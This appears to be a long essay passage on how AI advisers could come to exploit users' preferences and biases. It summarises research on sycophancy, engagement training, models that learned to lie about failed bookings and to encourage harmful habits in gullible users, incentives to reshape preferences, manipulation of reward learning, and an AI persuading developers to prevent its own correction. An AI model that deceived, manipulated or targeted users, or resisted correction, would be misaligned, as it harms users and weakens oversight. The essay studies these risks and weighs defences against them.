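So people who judged advice by its explanation apparently couldn't tell whether it was correct, while those who knew something about the subject could. Such knowledge would protect Maya on some subjects but not others. She knows whether she likes company, so a false claim about that would probably fail. But she has never climbed, so if the adviser explains that adults who start in autumn progress twice as fast, she can judge the claim only by the quality of the explanation.

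Fan and colleagues found that the most convincing explanations for wrong answers cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might. Flattery and emotional language usually lowered trust, so someone watching for those tactics would miss the more effective approach. People also trusted wrong answers more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

The result is about self-reported trust, and a score of 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants also lost nothing if they trusted a wrong answer. Other research suggests that people are more discerning about advice they might act on. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. The two findings are compatible because Fan and colleagues filtered out the least convincing explanations before participants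 saw them.

This study used no personal information. A convincing explanation for a wrong answer works on many people at once, as does the habit of describing rival books in a few flat words. Much of what current systems can do to mislead someone doesn't depend on inferring her preferences, so by itself it doesn't meet the definition of exploitative advice.

### Agreement fitted to the person

Personal information has a clearer effect on whether a system corrects people. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses a claim it should correct or question. If Maya truthfully says she enjoys walking, agreeing with her isn't sycophantic.

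The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a good adviser should challenge, qualify, or at least not simply endorse. They sent these messages to 14 models, with or without information about the user, and had another language model judge the replies. On a sample of 299 replies, its judgements matched the majority view of three human judges 92% of the time.

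Placing a profile of the user directly before her message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The models were not offered a commission or told to please anyone, so the profile was enough to shift their answers.

Inappropriate agreement also rose when the models read someone else's earlier conversation, so part of the effect did not come from knowing the user. A long piece of unrelated analytical text lowered agreement slightly. Personal talk may itself make a model more agreeable, perhaps because it makes the exchange resemble a friendly chat. The matched profile had the largest effect, but researchers who compared it only with no information at all would attribute the whole increase to the model's knowledge of the person.

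These users were synthetic, so nobody noticed the agreement or suffered from it, but there is some evidence about real users. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice can make people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts with others, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer exposure can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives.

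This kind of agreement is useful to an adviser with a commission because it requires no persuasion. Suppose Maya's profile says she thinks of herself as adventurous, and she writes that she'll surely love the course once she gets over her fear of heights. An honest adviser would ask how bad the fear is and suggest a trial session first, but a sycophantic one would tell her that this is just like her, and she would book. Because the mistake was hers to begin with and the adviser had only agreed with her, she would have little reason to suspect it.

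## Where self-serving aims come from, and how training might remove them

Knowing how to exploit Maya doesn't give an adviser a reason to do it, so the reason has to come from somewhere else. The adviser can use the same response model to find the message most likely to sell her the course or, just as easily, the one most likely to get her out walking with her friends.

An AI adviser could acquire self-serving aims in four ways. The company that runs it may tell it to sell things. Training may reward it for winning approval or keeping people engaged. Training may also reward it for accurate predictions about people, which are easier to make if it has made those people more predictable. Or it may have a long-term goal that is easier to reach if people do what it wants.

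### An operator's instruction

The evidence is strongest for this source, because researchers can test it simply by writing the instruction and observing how the model responds. The sponsored chatbots in the previous section mostly promoted what they were told to. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in two versions. In one they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The model produced manipulative behaviour when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour in the experiments.

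Making the adviser more obedient wouldn't help Maya, since an adviser that obeyed the climbing school perfectly would sell her the course. Its developer would have to train it to refuse some instructions from the businesses that pay for it. The law offers limited help. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A Saturday worth 5 instead of 8 would hardly count as significant harm, even if thousands of customers each lost one.

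### Training on approval and engagement

Training can also give a system a self-serving aim that nobody asked for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human ratings makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Developers first train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each reply y ends up proportional to

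π₀(y) exp(βr(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score and β is how hard the training pushes. This is the noisy-choice rule again, with each reply weighted by how often the model gave it to begin with.

Suppose Maya writes that she'll love the course once she gets over her fear of heights. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time and questions her plan 70% of the time. If agreeing scores 1 point higher than questioning, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and training with β = 3 raises it to 90%. If agreeing scores 1 point lower, training with β = 1 cuts agreement to 14%. A model that never agreed before training would not start to, because the formula multiplies the original probability of agreeing, which is zero.

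Average scores can be misleading when training is strong. Suppose every reply that questions Maya's plan scores 1. Of the replies that agree with it, 90% score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 4. Questioning scores higher on average (1 against 0.4), and gentle training (β = 0.3) slightly lowers the share of replies that agree, to 28%. But stronger training (β = 1) makes the charming replies so common that this share rises to 50%.

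Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. This assumes that someone can tell which of a user's beliefs are false, which is feasible for a wrong sum but much harder for Maya's forecast of her own enjoyment. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before training.

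Companies train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how many people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those people used them.

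The main training score came from paid annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs up, but used the predictions only to select training examples. On user conversations, one version scored higher than its predecessor on the reward model 70.7% of the time, yet it reduced use of the characters by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had pushed the training too far, and kept this win rate below 65% for later versions.

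This is good evidence that engagement is a real training target, but not that the characters manipulate anyone. People may have talked to them more because they were more enjoyable to talk to. Meta's method also improves each reply separately, so it doesn't directly reward a plan that takes many messages to work.

### Models that learned whom to target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward bad advice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model that had already had safety training. Over several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on that feedback.

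In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users described a harmful habit in a therapy-like conversation and liked replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

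At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore split those users into two groups, with background profiles that described one group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the gullible users gave better feedback when the model encouraged their habits.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. If each of a hundred users gives a thumbs up only to the kind of reply she likes, good advice for everyone earns 98 thumbs up, encouragement for everyone earns 2, and matching the reply to the user earns 100. A gain that small was enough for training to make the model separate the two groups. It still did so in a version where the profiles didn't label anyone as gullible.

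This is the training experiment that comes closest to exploitative advice. Nobody told the model to take advantage of anyone, and it treated users differently based on information about them. This was also personalisation in the ordinary sense, because the users who received the harmful advice were the ones who liked it.

Williams and colleagues tried the usual safeguards, which did poorly. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model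 scored the same as the original on the public tests.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it planned to deceive her. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if it does, a system can give self-serving advice without any thought of serving itself, and a search of its reasoning for selfish motives would usually find none.

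The users were language models, and the researchers decided what would please them. Conversations had only one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues say their setting about trying something harmful for the first time is unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which seems likely. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and programming questions. There is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to target people, but much less evidence about how often it does so in deployed systems.

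Real users may also resist in ways that simulated ones don't. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that become misaligned when they compete for simulated audiences, suggests that real people could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. This would protect Maya better against a false claim about the weather than against flattery about her courage.

### Why changing someone's preferences can pay

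In those experiments, the model learned what users would reward and produced it. A system that earns reward over many interactions can go further and change what people want.

Suppose training rewards Maya's adviser for each climbing course it sells her over ten weekends. She books 20% of the time when it recommends one, so recommending a course every weekend would sell 2 on average. The adviser could instead spend the first three weekends sending her films about climbers and articles that make walking clubs sound dull. It would sell nothing on those weekends, but she would come to want climbing more. If she then booked 60% of the time when it recommended a course on each of the other seven weekends, it would sell 4.2 on average.

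Training doesn't require the adviser to have any concept of a preference. If it sometimes happens to send the films first, and totals are higher when it does, training makes it send them first more often. Whether totals are higher depends on the length of the period. Over four weekends, the campaign earns 0.6 and ordinary recommendations earn 0.8, but over five weekends the campaign earns 1.2 and ordinary recommendations earn 1.

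Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They consider a system that can permanently change what a person wants. If the best long-run average reward it can get after the change is higher than any it could get without the change, every optimal plan over a long enough period includes making the change. The proof covers a simple world in which the results of actions are not random and the person has only two possible sets of preferences.

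Their example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. By his present standards, showing him one is worth −100 and leaving him alone is worth 0. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, showing him one is worth 100. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. By then Bob is satisfied, so asking him whether he likes his recommendations would reveal no problem. Gârbacea calls this kind of process "preference laundering", because the system's aims become the user's own wishes.

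*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a simulated recommender. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that the recommendations would satisfy more easily, and some preferences also made their choices less random. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over all ten steps of the interaction.

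The long-term recommender earned more engagement than the short-term one, 7.49 against 5.71, and moved most users into one small region of the possible preferences. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by what users had wanted at the start, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. On average, then, the long-term recommender made users more engaged with things they would not have valued at the start.

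The short-term recommender also shifted people's preferences, though less. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting has this property. The results show how the incentive works but can't show how easily real tastes shift. The evidence for language models is weaker still. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it did over one or two. They expect better methods to change that.

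### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Training a system to look only one step ahead would remove the reason to spend three weekends on films, but it can create other incentives to influence people. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses trust later, so a system that ignores the future has more reason to use it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead.

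Designers could instead change how they score the influence. A *path-specific objective* gives the system no credit for reward it gains by changing some protected part of the person, such as her preferences. For Maya, designers would score each plan as if her tastes had developed without the adviser. They would then count her as booking 20% of the time even after the films, so the campaign would earn 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 instead of 4.2, and ordinary recommendations would still earn 2.

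Carroll and colleagues say this approach hides an incentive rather than removing it, because the system plans with a deliberately inaccurate model of its own effects. It tries neither to change Maya's preferences nor to protect them, so the adviser will send the advert that sells best this weekend even if it puts her off walking for good. The designers also need to know how her tastes would have developed without the adviser, which nobody observes.

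Protecting Maya's preferences also doesn't protect her from the "Two places left" label. The label affects whether she acts on her values without changing them, so the adviser still gets full credit for the extra bookings. The designers could add her beliefs to the protected part, but then the adviser would get no credit for telling her that beginners stay close to the ground. To exclude only bad influence on her beliefs, the designers would first have to say which influence is bad.

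A penalty for shifting users' preferences gives the system an incentive not to shift them. Carroll and colleagues tested such a penalty in simulation by adding two scores to the engagement objective: how much users would have valued the recommendations under their initial preferences, and how much under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score based on initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

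The method did almost as well when the researchers estimated users' changing preferences from records of their choices. But they assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The penalty also discourages good changes in preferences along with bad ones. It would discourage an adviser from helping Maya discover a love of choral music, because she wouldn't have valued the concerts before the advice, or if she had received random recommendations instead.

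These difficulties arise because there is no single standard to judge by when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight standards. The table applies them to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and to Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The researchers adapted the second example from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

| How the objective judges each step | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
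|---|---|---|
| By his preferences at that moment | Converts him | It pays for making him easier to satisfy |
| By his final preferences | Converts him | It ignores everything he wanted before |
| By his initial preferences | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and it makes Derek a miserable poet |
| By the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | It can still push Derek into poetry, and gives no credit for growth that the system makes possible |
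| By his preferences at that moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | It may rule out nearly all useful action |
| By his present preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | It permits clickbait |
| By one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Depends on which set | Someone has to choose the set |
| By every set he might have, allowing only plans that none of them ranks below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | It may permit only doing nothing |

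People's views about their own preferences could help with the choice. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish between the preferences a person wants to have and how she wants those preferences to form. Maya may wish she were braver and still object to an adviser that shames her into it. On this view, an adviser could help her overcome her fear if she endorses both the result and the method. But an adviser with enough influence over her preferences could presumably influence that endorsement too.

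Franklin and colleagues also point out that behaviour often comes first and preferences follow. If the label gets Maya to book six climbing courses, she may become a climber even though the adviser only wanted the next sale. An adviser can therefore change her preferences without planning to, and removing only the incentive would not prevent this.

### Rewards for accurate prediction

Even a system whose only task is to predict people has an incentive to influence them if its reward depends on predictions that its own messages can make come true. Suppose it must predict each Friday whether Maya will walk or climb. If she is equally likely to do either, it will be right half the time on average, but it could be right every week by getting her to climb every time.

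Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems may have a similar reason to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to engage. In the 2022 simulation, choices were least random around one set of preferences. Under the noisy-choice rule, a user choosing between an item worth 1 to her and one worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% with β = 4. These are the β values at the two least random points in the simulation. A system that knows which item she likes gains by moving her from the first point to the second.

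This is weak evidence, because the researchers built the difference in predictability into the simulation. The incentive is also absent from much ordinary training. Centaur, for example, learned to predict choices that people had already made, so its answers couldn't affect those choices. The danger arises when a company keeps training a predictor on the behaviour of people who see its output, as with an adviser that learns from each weekend's bookings.

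The counterfactual oracle from the first section addresses this case because it earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing from making Maya predictable. The method relies on unread answers having no influence, on chance deciding which answers go unread, and on training teaching the oracle to behave the same way when people read its answers.

It also needs outcomes to score. If the adviser withholds one answer in fifty, only about one forecast a year can be scored for Maya, though a company could combine forecasts for thousands of customers. Those forecasts would still cover only weekends without advice, and the climbing school could use them to decide whom to target.

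### Long-term goals and learning on the job

Influence may help an adviser achieve any goal that outlasts the conversation. Suppose the adviser aims to be running the climbing school's bookings in five years. It then benefits if Maya trusts it, stops consulting her friends and doesn't complain about bad weekends, even if it earns no commission on the course.

Gorman and Armstrong raise this possibility for systems whose aims developers are still correcting. They expect developers to try some assumptions about human values, see what the system does, and then refine those assumptions. A powerful system might try to prevent the next correction, because it would achieve less of its current goal if developers replaced that goal. It could do this by persuading them that all is well.

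The case for this source rests more on such reasoning than on experiments with advisers. Self-serving aims arise this way only if a system has a goal that extends far enough into the future, understands that people's decisions affect that goal, and finds influence more effective than doing good work. Training on short conversations doesn't directly reward any of this. But the same reasoning applies to a great many goals, so developers couldn't rule the problem out just by avoiding commercial ones.

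A related result doesn't depend on the system having a distant goal. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study systems that learn their objective while already acting on it. As Gorman and Armstrong summarise it, the paper shows that such systems can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process.

For example, the adviser is told to ask Maya whether she prefers climbing or walking, then arrange whichever she names. She is equally likely to prefer either. The adviser succeeds in arranging climbing 90% of the time, but walking only 50% of the time because her friends are often busy. If it asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, it succeeds 70% of the time.

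The adviser could instead ask a leading question, such as "You're not one of those people who'd rather just go for a walk, are you?" Suppose that everyone who prefers climbing still says so, but 80% of those who prefer walking also say climbing. Maya then says climbing with probability 0.9, and the adviser's measured success rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. The chance that she gets what she actually prefers falls to 50%. The adviser has followed its instructions and raised its measured success by choosing which objective it would learn.

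### Assistance games

An *assistance game* removes that gain by treating the person's answer, along with whatever else she says and does, as evidence about her preferences. The system's goal is to satisfy those preferences, which exist before it asks, but it starts out uncertain about what they are. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both worked on the recommender simulation, helped develop the idea.

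In an assistance game, the adviser knows that the leading question makes most walkers say "climbing". After hearing that answer, it puts the probability that Maya prefers climbing at only 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. It expects to satisfy her 50% of the time with the leading question and 70% with the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one. It also has a motive to accept correction, because Maya's objections are evidence about the goal it is trying to reach.

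The argument depends on the adviser correctly understanding how the walker's words reflect her preferences. If it wrongly believes that walkers answer the leading question truthfully, it will again expect to succeed 86% of the time by asking that question, so it will ask it. Making the adviser uncertain about her preferences doesn't teach it how her words relate to them. Her behaviour doesn't either, because many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same choices.

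The standard version also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption can undermine existing alignment methods, because they may reward a system for influencing a person's preferences in ways the person doesn't want. An adviser that tries to satisfy whatever Maya wants next month can do so by changing what she wants. Each of the table's eight standards is a possible rule for handling preferences that change.

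An assistance game also has to specify whom the system assists. If the climbing school builds the adviser to learn and satisfy the school's preferences, Maya becomes part of the environment, and the adviser's uncertainty about what the school wants doesn't protect her. So the design addresses the problem of learning on the job fairly well when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't address an operator's instruction. A chatbot trained to earn a thumbs up isn't a player in such a game just because it is described as an assistant.

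### Withholding knowledge of biases

Gorman and Armstrong propose limiting what the system knows rather than changing its aim. Developers would teach it people's preferences directly, instead of having it learn people's biases and then deduce their preferences from behaviour. Whatever its aim, an adviser that didn't know how the label affected Maya would have to offer her something she valued. The proposal could therefore, in principle, help with bad aims from all four sources.

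It assumes developers can obtain the preferences some other way. Asking people isn't reliable. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to use trial and error, but that involves letting the system learn from human behaviour, which also contains information about biases.

The ignorance is also hard to maintain after deployment. The simulated video recommender started with only users' preferences, then learned their biases from what they watched. Maya's adviser could discover the label in the same way, by using it on some weekends and not on others. Preventing this would mean not letting the adviser learn from her responses, which would remove much of what makes it useful.

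Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a system may hold years of records it can't yet interpret, and later learn to interpret them. In their model, the system would jump from knowing nothing about a user to using everything in its records. A company that withheld knowledge of biases from today's adviser but kept Maya's bookings would be relying on later systems being no better at interpreting them.

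## What greater intelligence would add, and what could limit it

No superintelligent adviser exists to test, so claims about what one could do with Maya's records have to rest on mathematics that applies to any system or on extrapolation from today's models.

### Better questions, arguments and plans

Suppose the adviser thinks Maya is equally likely to be any of sixteen types of customer, and she truthfully answers yes-or-no questions. It needs 8.4 questions on average to find her type if it asks about one type at a time, but only four if each question splits the remaining types in half. Gârbacea notes that well-chosen questions can quickly locate a person's preferences. The adviser could also learn about Maya without openly asking her anything. It could offer her a cheap solitary activity and an expensive sociable one, and she might not realise that her choice gives it information about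 her type.

No system could identify Maya's type in fewer than four yes-or-no questions, because each answer can at best halve the number of equally likely types. If she gives the answer that fits her type only 88% of the time, as in the novelty example, even the best questioner needs at least eight or nine answers on average to be sure of her type. A more intelligent system needs fewer questions mainly because it knows more about people before it starts. If it can tell from Maya's writing that only four of the types are plausible, two truthful answers are enough.

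Greater intelligence would also give the adviser more arguments to choose from. Suppose the effects of possible messages on Maya follow a bell curve, and the adviser sends the one it predicts will work best. The table shows how much more effective that message would be than an average one, in standard deviations. The last column assumes that predicted and actual effects correlate at 0.2, about the same correlation digital twins achieved when predicting differences between people.

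| Messages to choose from | Gain with perfect predictions | Gain with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 |

A system that predicts perfectly does better choosing from ten messages than a poor predictor does choosing from a million. A superintelligent adviser would therefore gain more from predicting Maya's reactions more accurately than from thinking of more things to say. It might beat these figures by inventing a new kind of argument, but it would have no record of how people respond to such arguments.

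Accurate prediction matters even more in long plans. Suppose a plan to turn Maya into a keen climber has ten steps and fails if the adviser misjudges her reaction to any of them. An adviser that predicts each reaction with 90% accuracy completes the plan about 35% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy completes it about 90% of the time. The difference is smaller if the adviser can watch her reactions and change the plan as it goes.

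### What no amount of intelligence can find

No analysis can get more information about Maya from her records than they contain. A superintelligent adviser that saw only her choices still couldn't tell the novelty-liking Maya from the reversed one. Her records also can't show that a friend will move away in March, or that she will twist her ankle in her first lesson.

A superintelligent system also can't discover a preference that doesn't exist. If Maya has no settled view of climbing, there may be no fact about how much she lost by following the advice.

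These gaps limit an adviser that wants to help her more than one that wants to sell to her.

### How AI compares with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI can already persuade people better than experts can. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

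In the first three experiments, people exchanged typed messages with a persuader about one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. They rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. They competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies.

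In the first two experiments, AI moved people's views by 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's, and in the third experiment the canvassers' effect was 5.9 points smaller than AI's. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

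The researchers then coached some of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments. They also limited one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
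| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

When limited to human pace, AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human pace. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener.

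In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI can be more persuasive than human experts, but that doesn't mean it can persuade anyone of anything. More than half of the people who opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to AI. The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation.

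More information would probably bring diminishing returns. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in total. AI already wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation, assuming one message per turn. Maya would need over twenty minutes to read three times as many, however quickly a more intelligent adviser could write them.

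The experiments also favoured AI in some ways. The persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and a friend who knows Maya might persuade her better than a championship debater would. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The listeners had volunteered for a paid study and risked at most £1.

But these results don't set an upper limit on AI persuasion either. The researchers told the models to persuade mainly by giving information, whereas a superintelligent adviser might find the fifty words most likely to persuade Maya. The experiments also weren't designed to test how much more persuasive AI could be if it inferred what each listener values.

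### What might hold a superintelligent adviser back

Maya's behaviour is partly random, so no adviser can be sure what she will do next Saturday, but an adviser on commission cares about her total bookings. If she has a 60% chance of booking each weekend, it can expect about 30 bookings in 50 weekends, with about a 95% chance that the total will be between 23 and 37. Randomness gives more protection when a plan depends on one decision, such as whether to release an oracle from its box. Even then, an adviser with a 60% chance of success per attempt would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

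The adviser also has no feedback on messages that nobody has sent. It could predict how people would respond, and larger models of human behaviour already predict better in unfamiliar experiments. It could also test them. A company with a million customers could try a thousand messages in one weekend, each on a thousand people. Lack of feedback therefore offers little protection in ordinary commerce, where a failed message has almost no consequences for the sender. It offers more protection when the adviser has only one chance or when a failure would expose what it was doing.

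Bad outcomes could make Maya distrust the adviser. Suppose 20% of an honest adviser's recommendations disappoint her, compared with 50% from an adviser that always follows the commission. If she starts 90% sure that hers is honest, three disappointments in a row lower her confidence to 37%.

A patient adviser would base its advice on its commission on only one weekend in ten. It would then disappoint her 23% of the time, and by the usual statistical standards she would need about 1,400 weekends, or 28 years at fifty weekends a year, to distinguish that rate from 20%. Her distrust still helps, because it makes the adviser give up nine-tenths of the bad sales it could have attempted.

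She can also ignore the adviser, but she loses a lot by ignoring a very good one. Suppose her weekends would be worth 5 on average without advice, the adviser can always find her one worth 8, and its sponsors' offers are worth 3. It could recommend the sponsors' offers up to 60% of the time before she would do better alone. If it could find her weekends worth 13, that share would rise to 80%. A more capable adviser can therefore exploit her more often while still leaving her better off than without it.

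### Rival advisers

If Maya can consult several advisers, each has a reason to give better advice than the others. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study when this is enough to give a person good advice even though none of the advisers shares her aims. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' values comes close to her own:

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c ≈ u(a, y).

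Here U₁ to Uₖ are the advisers' payoffs, and u is her own payoff, when she takes action a and the state of the world is y. The weights w can't be negative, and c is any constant.

In one example, a doctor consults several AI models, each with the objective of helping patients recover but also a bias towards one company's drugs. If every drug has a model that favours it, averaging the models' objectives cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's own aim.

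Suppose Maya has two advisers, one that favours climbing and one that favours kayaking. Each values her enjoyment, plus a commission worth 4 if she books its sponsor's course. The last column shows what happens if the climbing school owns both advisers.

| Activity | Worth to Maya | Worth to the climbing adviser | Worth to the kayaking adviser | Worth to each adviser if the school owns both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
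| Walk | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Climbing | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Kayaking | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

In one version of the model, the advisers announce their rules for giving advice and Maya picks the one that will serve her best. If each recommends its own course, she gets 5 from either. Suppose she picks the climbing adviser. The kayaking adviser then gets only 5, but it can win Maya over and get 8 by recommending the walk. The climbing adviser can't win her back with its course, so she ends up with the walk, although each adviser would rather have sold her its own course.

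The advisers' values meet the condition exactly. Adding the two together, multiplying by 1.5 and subtracting 16 gives Maya's own values.

If the school owns both advisers, each gains most when she climbs, so neither has a reason to recommend the walk. Adding more advisers owned by the school doesn't change this, and no weighting of their values puts the walk first. Separate companies that each earned only from their own sales might still compete for her, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that an adviser's gain depends on what she does, not on whom she consults.

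To see how often the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films under 100 variations of a prompt. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination of these ratings had a squared error more than 70% smaller than that of the best single prompt. A simple average did worse than the best single prompt, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets, adding a second adviser usually helped the user significantly.

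The theory assumes that Maya knows each adviser's rule and can work out how well it would serve her, which would be hard if the advisers were far more intelligent than she is. It also assumes that all the advisers have the same information, so it doesn't cover one that knows far more than its rivals. Thinking ahead might help the advisers cooperate with each other. If they meet the same customers every week, each might realise that undercutting the others will reduce its own later sales, and stop doing it.

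Competing advisers may also be similar despite their different brands, because many companies can build advisers on the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers of such models could bias a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If Maya has only one adviser, she is back in the situation that *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies, where a single adviser has different aims from its listener.

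### Protections outside the adviser's training

A company or regulator could limit what the adviser remembers. If it forgets Maya after each conversation, it can't learn her threshold from past refusals or carry out a plan that takes ten weekends. But it also forgets that her friends walk on Saturdays, so its honest advice gets worse.

The adviser could recover some of that information by asking a few good questions, and it may not need much. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents were given basic demographic facts about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where they were equally persuasive. An adviser that persuades by making a large number of claims needs no records about the person.

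Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a system adapts to each user but keeps the same safety rules for everyone. One such rule might forbid hiding a sponsored product's price, even from users who would readily accept it. Someone would still have to write rules that cover the methods a superintelligent adviser might find.

Disclosing the commission gives a rational Maya a reason to discount the adviser's praise, but the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment did little to protect real readers. Requiring the adviser to show its best unsponsored option alongside the sponsored one, in equal detail, might help more. Maya would then see the walk as well as the course. The adviser would still decide which unsponsored option to call the best, so someone would need to check that choice too.

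A second adviser could do some of the checking, since people seem to have trouble spotting inaccurate claims themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. The researchers checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web, and Maya's second adviser could do the same. It could also mention the ninety-minute journey, which a check of the first adviser's claims would not reveal.

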